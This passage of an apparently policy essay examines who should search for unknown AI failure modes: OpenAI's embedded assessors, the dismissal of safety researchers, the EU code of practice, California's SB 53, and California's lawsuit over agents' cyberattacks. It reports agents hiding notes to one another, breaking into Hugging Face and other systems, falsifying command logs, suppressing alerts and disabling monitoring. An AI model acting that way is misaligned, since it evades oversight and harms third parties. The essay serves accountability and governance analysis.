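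METR's search is the closest to open-ended. It can examine only one chosen training run, but within that run it sets its own priorities and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something larger, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two reached a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors without settling its scope.

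Transluce assesses OpenAI's alignment testing. If none of the company's tests would reveal messages between agents' sessions, Transluce could notice that and tell the company. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider closer to the people who make those decisions, which matters more for accountability than another set of test scores.

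Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI's own researchers monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it does seem closer to strengthening OpenAI's search than to checking it. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire has some wish to stay separate.

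### Complaints about the programme, and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the tool employees use to message one another. In her view, an employee who had no access to Slack and could talk only to pre-approved colleagues would not be much of an employee. She also complained, in the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all.

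In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual members of the assessors' teams and the staff they may question. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but these points come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

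OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, wrote that OpenAI is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Some of this is fair, since no law is known to have forced the company to let anyone in, and all four assessors are credible.

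The point about standards is weaker. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, so OpenAI had a starting point, even if the standard wasn't written for teams that stay for months. Anthropic had also published much broader terms a month earlier.

thezvi makes the criticism that bears most directly on accountability. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might therefore find a new way for a model to misbehave without learning whether employees had already reported it, or who had decided to carry on.

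### Why assessors need to talk to staff

Suppose a team from Apollo were working at the invented tester's company on the terms it has at OpenAI. The team couldn't read the chat channel where the tester mentioned her agent's notes, and the records it could request wouldn't flag the notes. It could ask for the code itself if it knew what to look for. The team would learn about the notes most quickly if the tester said over lunch that her agent had been doing something odd.

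If she isn't on the approved list, though, Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation gets far. Even if it doesn't have to, Apollo can't publish what she said unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The company has a reasonable argument for requiring confirmation, since a remark at lunch can be mistaken, and Apollo is allowed to disclose when the company refuses to confirm something. The rule about approved contacts harms the search more, because it makes the company predict who will know something useful. A company that could predict this would already have a fairly good idea of what was wrong.

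Staff also know about things that happened outside the period an assessor is examining. The formal scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues began on 26 June, but OpenAI's researchers told them about the earlier message boards. Von Arx says more generally that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy matters because an employee may be describing her own manager's mistake.

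### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring.

In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in public, and denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.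 OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

The researchers deny that they mishandled information outside the company's established procedures. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further detail, although talking to METR was his job. In an open letter to the board and several of OpenAI's advisory bodies, the three say that Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and had support from some directors and executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

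Wang's case seems to be different. She says the company told her the reason was her access to an executive's email inbox. By her account, OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. The researchers also deny leaking details to *The Information* about new model designs that make reasoning harder to monitor.

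OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, or whether it had told the researchers. It is also unclear exactly which rules applied while Korbak was dealing with METR, since the letter says that the company was writing its policies during the investigation. The researchers inferred OpenAI's motive, and OpenAI's denial comes from the party they accuse. There may have been three different reasons. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical grounds for keeping good reasons private.

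The effect on the remaining staff may matter more to the search for failure modes than who is right about the dismissals. An employee on Apollo's approved list knows that OpenAI dismissed a colleague, who says it was over how he talked to METR. If she can't tell what he did wrong, her safest course is to tell Apollo as little as possible. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whether or not the dismissals were justified.

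The former employees were also among the sharpest critics of the November programme. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. The former employees have an obvious grievance, but the published terms do give assessors far less access than an employee would have.

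### What assessors give up for access

An assessor who needs a company's permission to work has a reason to avoid annoying it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good case to examine because its terms are largely public and METR was working on a second project at OpenAI at nearly the same time.

Money was probably the smallest problem. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so OpenAI could not have put much financial pressure on it. But OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators back in. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site and got six only because the company invited them back twice. It is less clear who pays for the other three assessors' work at OpenAI.

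The agreed scope determined which questions the investigators could ask. They could disagree with OpenAI about its agents' motives, but they did not examine its managers' decisions because the scope left out the company's safeguards and internal investigation.

OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state at the start that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but it is much better than no statement. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms. Their researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. OpenAI thus gave the same two organisations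 different rights within a few weeks, so how much the public learned depended on what each agreement happened to allow.

Companies have legitimate reasons for caution, since an assessor could leak secrets to a rival, deliberately or by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of which involved the theft of a key to public models, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Whether people can monitor a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR. An assessor could know that a new model was harder to monitor and be unable to establish or explain why.

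METR and Redwood had no power to make OpenAI fix what they found. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability they found in its live safeguards, and it may well have done so, but they had not verified the fixes when they published. An internal auditor could check the fixes months later, when a visiting researcher may no longer have access.

METR has been fairly open about these pressures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the four companies, although it stands by its conclusions. One reader of the report cited a footnote acknowledging that a company could have left the process silently at any time, and that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The reader concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. Another reader, commenting on the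 report by Wijk and colleagues, thought OpenAI had taken full credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. This reader wanted access and editorial independence like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

### A body with the power to give orders

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos think independent overseers should be able to make decisions that a company must follow. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 after several crises and which can order Meta to remove or restore particular posts. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose similar bodies for frontier developers.

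Such a body would have money that the company could not take back. It would choose its own members, who would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and lose their seats only for good cause. It would publish reasons for its decisions. Some decisions would bind the company, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest. The body would also judge the company against standards that the company couldn't change for its own convenience. That last condition would make more difference than it might appear to, because in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework.

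Yoshino and Lemos credit Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now form a majority on the company's board. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override it using powers that few people understand. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the trust has ever made the company do anything.

The Oversight Board has a longer record, with more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and by the board's own count Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations. A company can therefore tolerate outsiders who overrule it. But the recommendations, which are closer than the rulings to decisions about how to design or train a system, are advisory. Meta also loses very little by wrongly removing a post, while a developer that halts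 a large training run for two months could lose its lead.

The board is also a poor model for searching for failure modes. It rules on disputes that users or Meta bring to it, and nobody would have referred the message board to it in May 2026, because nobody had recognised a dispute. A similar body for AI would need investigators to tell it what was happening inside the company. Yoshino and Lemos call their board a work in progress and accept that moderating content is different from governing AI. They also want legislation, because such a body can bind a company only if the company agrees.

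### Whether assessors can answer for the search

An assessor can be accountable for the part of the search she agreed to do. If METR's samples from OpenAI's training run plainly showed agents passing messages and METR overlooked them, OpenAI and the public could fairly ask why, but they couldn't fairly ask the same about a run METR never saw. Six people, or even sixty, will see only a small part of a developer's training runs, so someone inside the company has to answer for the company's choice of where to look.

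To be accountable for the whole search, assessors would have to decide which runs to examine, stay as long as the developer kept training models, and have some way to make the company act, besides having better access. They would then be running much of the company's risk management, and someone else would have to assess them. Making them accountable in name only would be worse than not making them accountable at all, because executives could answer any question about an unexpected failure by pointing out that METR had been working inside the company.

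Assessors are more useful when they make executives explain themselves. With the access it has at Anthropic, METR could report that the company had not searched some part of its records, or that a warning had gone unanswered for six months. Anthropic couldn't veto the finding, and its directors could then ask management a specific question. But they wouldn't have to ask, and the public has no right to an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI also set up their programmes voluntarily and could choose not to renew them.

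## The view that law and public bodies must assign the duty

People who want the law to assign the duty of searching for failures point out that nearly everything developers have promised is voluntary. Anthropic could end METR's access without anyone else's consent, just as it withdrew its pledge to pause. A legislature can also weaken a law, but it has to act in public, and a company can't change the law alone.

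The law can also impose consequences for a poor search. A fine or a court order makes the company bear some of the loss that a failure it missed causes to strangers. Directors and shareholders then have to worry about neglecting the duty, even if they care little about safety.

Public bodies can also examine multiple companies without their permission. METR compiled its list of 44 incidents from four developers that had agreed to take part. A regulator with legal powers could demand similar records from a developer that refused, and could warn one company about a failure it had seen at another.

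Supporters of this view usually want the developer to keep searching for failure modes, rather than have officials do all of it. The developer would have to answer to somebody outside the company for how well it searched.

### What the European code asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

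The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a safety framework, give the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) an unredacted copy, and explain every later change in a changelog. Signatories also promise to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the promise, but a company that relaxed its criteria to keep up with a rival would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

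The chapter's eighth commitment divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages these risks, and senior managers own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and may not also run the research or product business that creates the risk. A chief audit executive or equivalent gives the board assurance that these arrangements work. The company must give these people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can raise concerns. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written for an imaginary developer, combines these duties with California's in a single document, which suggests that a company can comply with both through one system.

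The code also gives outside evaluators of released models better terms than OpenAI offered METR and Redwood for their test of its monitoring. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released versions, including their reasoning text, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

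Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the deadline depends on the harm. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI announced its agents' role a day after identifying them, so it would have met the five-day deadline. The notes that agents left for each other in May would almost certainly not have counted as a serious incident.

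### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and makes sure its own rules are carried out. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

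The state attorney general can therefore sue a company for breaking its own policy, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This partly addresses the worry about companies rewriting their promises, because a promise is enforceable until the company changes it. But SB 53 mostly lets the company decide what its framework contains, and each added promise gives the state another possible reason to sue. A lawyer might well advise a company not to promise to search for unknown failures. Stelling and colleagues found almost no such promises in the frameworks they scored, although the law is too recent to be the main reason.

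The definition of a catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

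Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

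If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Hundreds of agents can therefore break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a report. The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has suggested that it did $1 billion of damage. Only the last category might apply, because some agents falsified the record of the commands they had run. OpenAI could reply that those false entries were small experiments and showed no greater risk of catastrophe. Reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

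SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Signatories that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
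| Who must answer inside the company | Named roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Left to the company, which must describe its internal governance |
| Reportable incidents | Serious harm to people, fundamental rights, infrastructure, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer |
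| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Staff protections | The EU's whistleblower directive; a duty to promote a healthy risk culture | A ban on retaliation against staff who work on these risks; an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
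| Models used only internally | Covered during development if they later go on the EU market; unclear if they never do | Covered |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Its duties begin in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how they will work. In California, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given companies a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, but also to look for the least demanding certifier.

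### Which employees the law protects

SB 53's staff protections are quite strong for the people they cover. If an employee works on critical safety risks, a frontier developer may not punish her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on its response. It must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though it doesn't have to share them with any officer or director the employee accuses.

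The two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about weak monitoring might have used that channel, and the directors would then have received their warning by the end of the quarter. It would have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed less. This part of the law does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so it probably would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, whatever he said in them.

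To get the strongest legal protection, the invented tester needs reasonable cause to believe that the notes in her agent's code reveal a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. At first she believes only that the notes are odd. The protection begins after someone has judged how serious a finding is, and she needs help before then.

European staff can rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter thought it left gaps. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous disclosures about AI. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

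### Does either text require a search for unknown failures?

The European code comes closest to assigning this duty. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that could stem from their model, using sources that include serious incidents and near misses with similar models. They must then test the model in an open-ended way, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". If METR published a report of agents passing notes at one company, a signatory elsewhere would have to take it into account.

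However, open-ended testing appears in the part of the code about analysing risks that the company has already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand those risks better. A company could therefore limit the testing to cyberattacks and never check whether its agents write to one another. Signatories are supposed to interpret the code's terms in light of their purpose, so a company might have trouble defending such a narrow approach if the AI Office noticed it.

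SB 53 has no comparable requirement. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it need not promise to look for anything else. The word "foreseeable" in the definition of catastrophic risk applies to the harm, not to how it comes about. An unsupervised cyberattack is a foreseeable harm even if nobody foresaw that agents would prepare it on a message board. A developer that took this definition seriously would have to ask what new routes might lead to the listed harms, but the law only allows this and does not require it.

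### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, according to the complaint, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit. No court has yet tested these allegations.

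The state is suing under two general laws instead of directly under SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state uses this law to accuse OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and of letting agents enter other people's systems. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

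This choice of laws affects what the state has to prove. Under SB 53, it would have to show that an incident met the definition, while nuisance law has no list of AI failures. If the state wins, a developer could be liable for a failure mode that no framework or statute had named. But a general law gives developers much less advance guidance on how hard they have to look for failures.

California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. The higher figure is the company's own count and does not mean that 80 cyberattacks took place, as IBTimes UK points out. Some of the incidents may have been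 trivial, and "lost control" can cover anything from a blocked request to the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta's public remark that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" suggests they were more alike than anyone has shown.

The complaint does describe some others, alleging that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK adds a claim that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint simplifies the timing of the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, but the company's August report describes an internal alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

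Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as one of the main charges. If the accusation is true, even a state with subpoena powers went weeks without getting a full list of failures from one company. OpenAI may have legal grounds for some of the redactions, which a judge can examine.

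The state wants court orders that would end the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance. According to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it might count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The orders and the loss of profits matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

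In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He called OpenAI's response since July "extensive and transparent", pointed to its technical and independent reports, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

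He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations. But the state had not ignored them. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes wider monitoring of whether the AI industry was obeying state law. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. Other companies having the same problem is also a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

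### When the company decides what to disclose

OpenAI's own approach to disclosure covers some failures that SB 53 doesn't. Pusateri says the company has created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. An agent can do that without hurting anyone, so the framework could cover the message board in May, which state law would not have required OpenAI to report. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also announced in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No known rule required that announcement, and anyone looking for failures at another developer would want to know about it.

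The comparison with the state's figures shows the limits of relying on this. If more than 50 incidents remained unpublished, OpenAI decided which ones the public would hear about and when. It may have sensibly published the serious cases and left out the rest, but outsiders can't check without the full list, and they can't ask another company for an equivalent one. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company can leave out a good deal without violating that rule.

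### What government institutes can find

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no powers of this kind. It tests models before release under agreements with developers, and can bring skills and secret information that few private assessors have. The chairs of the European code say AISI recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying far more than governments usually do and shortening its hiring process.

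Such institutes can find failures that developers have misjudged. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The centre's staff combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is only one example, from a released product, and OpenAI had good reason to publicise a quick repair.

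AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, open its incident records, delay a release or repair a fault. As the code's chairs put it, AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce". It learns about unreleased research models, such as the one mainly responsible for the July attack, only if the developer chooses to disclose them. If OpenAI declined to mention a message board, AISI would have no right to demand the transcripts.

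The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office request documents, evaluate models and demand changes, and the Commission can impose fines. But when the Act's code of practice appeared in 2025, its chairs warned that the office's few staff spent their time meeting urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for enforcement. They proposed a foresight unit to do this and wanted the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission may have hired many people since, but the warning shows that a public body, like the companies it supervises, can leave this work unassigned.

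### Shared reports and an independent investigator

SB 53 creates the beginnings of a shared reporting system. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized summary of combined figures every year from January 2027. The summaries could show whether deception by models is becoming more common, but a developer would struggle to use them to find a fault in its own systems without knowing what the agents did, what the monitors missed and which repair worked.

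The incident logs METR has proposed would produce more useful information because they would include events far short of a catastrophe. A public body could collect the logs, remove trade secrets, and circulate a technical description to other developers, within days when several companies use the same software. In July, for instance, other developers would have benefited from knowing that agents were using a package store to communicate, even before anyone had worked out who was at fault.

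Some people also want a public investigator for AI like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence but doesn't punish anyone. After the July attack, such an investigator could have asked about the decisions Wijk and colleagues had to leave out, such as the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. It could also have told OpenAI to preserve its records. The European code warns that the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they realise they need it.

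California's lawsuit shows why an attorney general is a poor substitute for an investigator whose only job is to explain what happened. Bonta has to prove that somebody broke the law, and OpenAI has good reason to tell him as little as the law permits. An investigator might get franker answers, especially if a company's opponents couldn't use the investigator's report in court. But victims would dislike that restriction, and somebody still has to be able to punish a company that behaved recklessly. The simplest solution is to keep both offices and limit what the investigator may pass to the attorney general.

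An investigator would usually arrive after something had gone wrong, so how much it helped to find unknown failures would depend on how minor an event it was allowed to examine. If the threshold were death or $1 billion in damage, it could not have examined anything that OpenAI's agents did in May, June and July. If the threshold included near misses, it would receive far more reports than it could investigate, and it would need people who understand frontier models to choose among them.

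### Objections to putting the duty in law

Many engineers would first object that law is slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is fast for a government, but a judgment could take years, and OpenAI has already replaced much of its monitoring. Statutes are also hard to update. Under SB 53, a state department regularly advises on the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not on its list of reportable incidents. If models begin to fail in a way that fits none of the list's four categories, the legislature would have to amend the law.

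Supporters answer that a law needn't describe each failure. It can require a continuing search and leave the methods to people who can change them quickly, as the European code does when it calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art. A regulator can then judge whether a company's search was reasonable for its time. This argument supports a legal duty to search, but it doesn't show that the law could stop a dangerous test within hours.

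A more serious objection is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for failures. The deadlines in both texts start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. A developer that searches thoroughly will have more to report, attract more bad publicity and give prosecutors more evidence, while one that barely searches can truthfully say it has nothing to report. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes and gave investigators its own count of incidents. California is now using that count against it, which might lead a cautious lawyer at another company to conclude that not counting is safer.

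The European code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Neither protection would change that lawyer's advice, because the attorney general can still use what the company finds. It would be better to penalise the failure to search as well as the failure to report, and to reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. A developer that had counted nothing would then have to explain why. SB 53 penalises a failure to search only when a company's own framework promises a search, so other companies still have an incentive not to look.

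Listed risks may also become the only ones anyone examines. Once a law names certain harms, safety staff have to produce evidence about them by fixed dates, and people working on anything else will find it harder to get time and computing power. An investigation of the tester's agent, with its notes in code comments, would have to compete for staff attention with a biological weapons assessment that the company must publish before releasing its model. Supporters can reply, correctly, that companies chose narrow lists before any law required them to, and that the European code at least directs signatories to look further. But a promise to look further is much harder to check than a completed test. Regulators would have to ask what a company's open-ended testing had found and what the company did in response, and be suspicious if the testing never found anything.

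Public bodies also face commercial pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI-related companies brought $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is some evidence of independence, but an official who halted a large training run for months would put part of the state's budget at risk.

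### The federal position

The United States has no general federal law that assigns these duties to frontier developers. The federal government has relied mainly on the voluntary White House Accord and has opposed state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

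Developers and some officials argue that a single national rule would be easier to follow than several state laws with different deadlines and definitions, and that states lack the expertise to supervise frontier models. These are reasonable arguments for a federal law, but weaker ones for removing state laws before one exists.

SB 53 allows for a national system. California may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. The state law also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Congress could therefore extend the duty to search to every frontier developer in the country, or cancel California's requirements and replace them with very little.

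## When to review: by calendar, after set events, or continuously

Whoever is accountable for the search has to decide when to carry it out. A safety team, audit unit, embedded assessor or regulator can work carefully and still report on a system the company has since replaced. They can review on fixed dates, after events listed in advance, or continuously with the help of software.

### Schedules now in force

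The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

OpenAI relies less on dates. When it announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it promised to update it as capabilities, evaluations and legal rules developed. Version 2 of its older Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework 16 months later, after an attack and a worrying test result.

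In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve developers' policies, including Google DeepMind's, covered when or how often to evaluate models. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve provided for updates to the policy itself.

| Source of the schedule | What someone reviews | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risks from its models, and its safeguards | Every 3 to 6 months |
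| Anthropic's policy | Whether the company followed its own procedures | About once a year |
| OpenAI's announcement | Its Frontier Governance Framework | As capabilities, evaluations and rules change |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's safety framework | At least once a year |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from internal use, in summaries for the state | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
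| EU code of practice | A signatory's safety framework and its compliance with it | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think either has become inadequate |
| Usual practice in internal audit | High-risk areas | About once a year |
| Usual practice in internal audit | Other areas | Every 1 to 3 years |

A quarterly review of models isn't necessarily stricter than a yearly review of a policy document, because the two reviews do different jobs. Gomez and colleagues also separate how often auditors examine an area from how often they reconsider which areas to examine. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the organisation's risks at least yearly, and the accompanying guidance suggests reviewing that assessment every quarter. For unknown failures, reconsidering which areas to examine matters more, because a company could audit its biological, cyber and research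 risks four times a year without anyone asking whether its agents were writing to one another.

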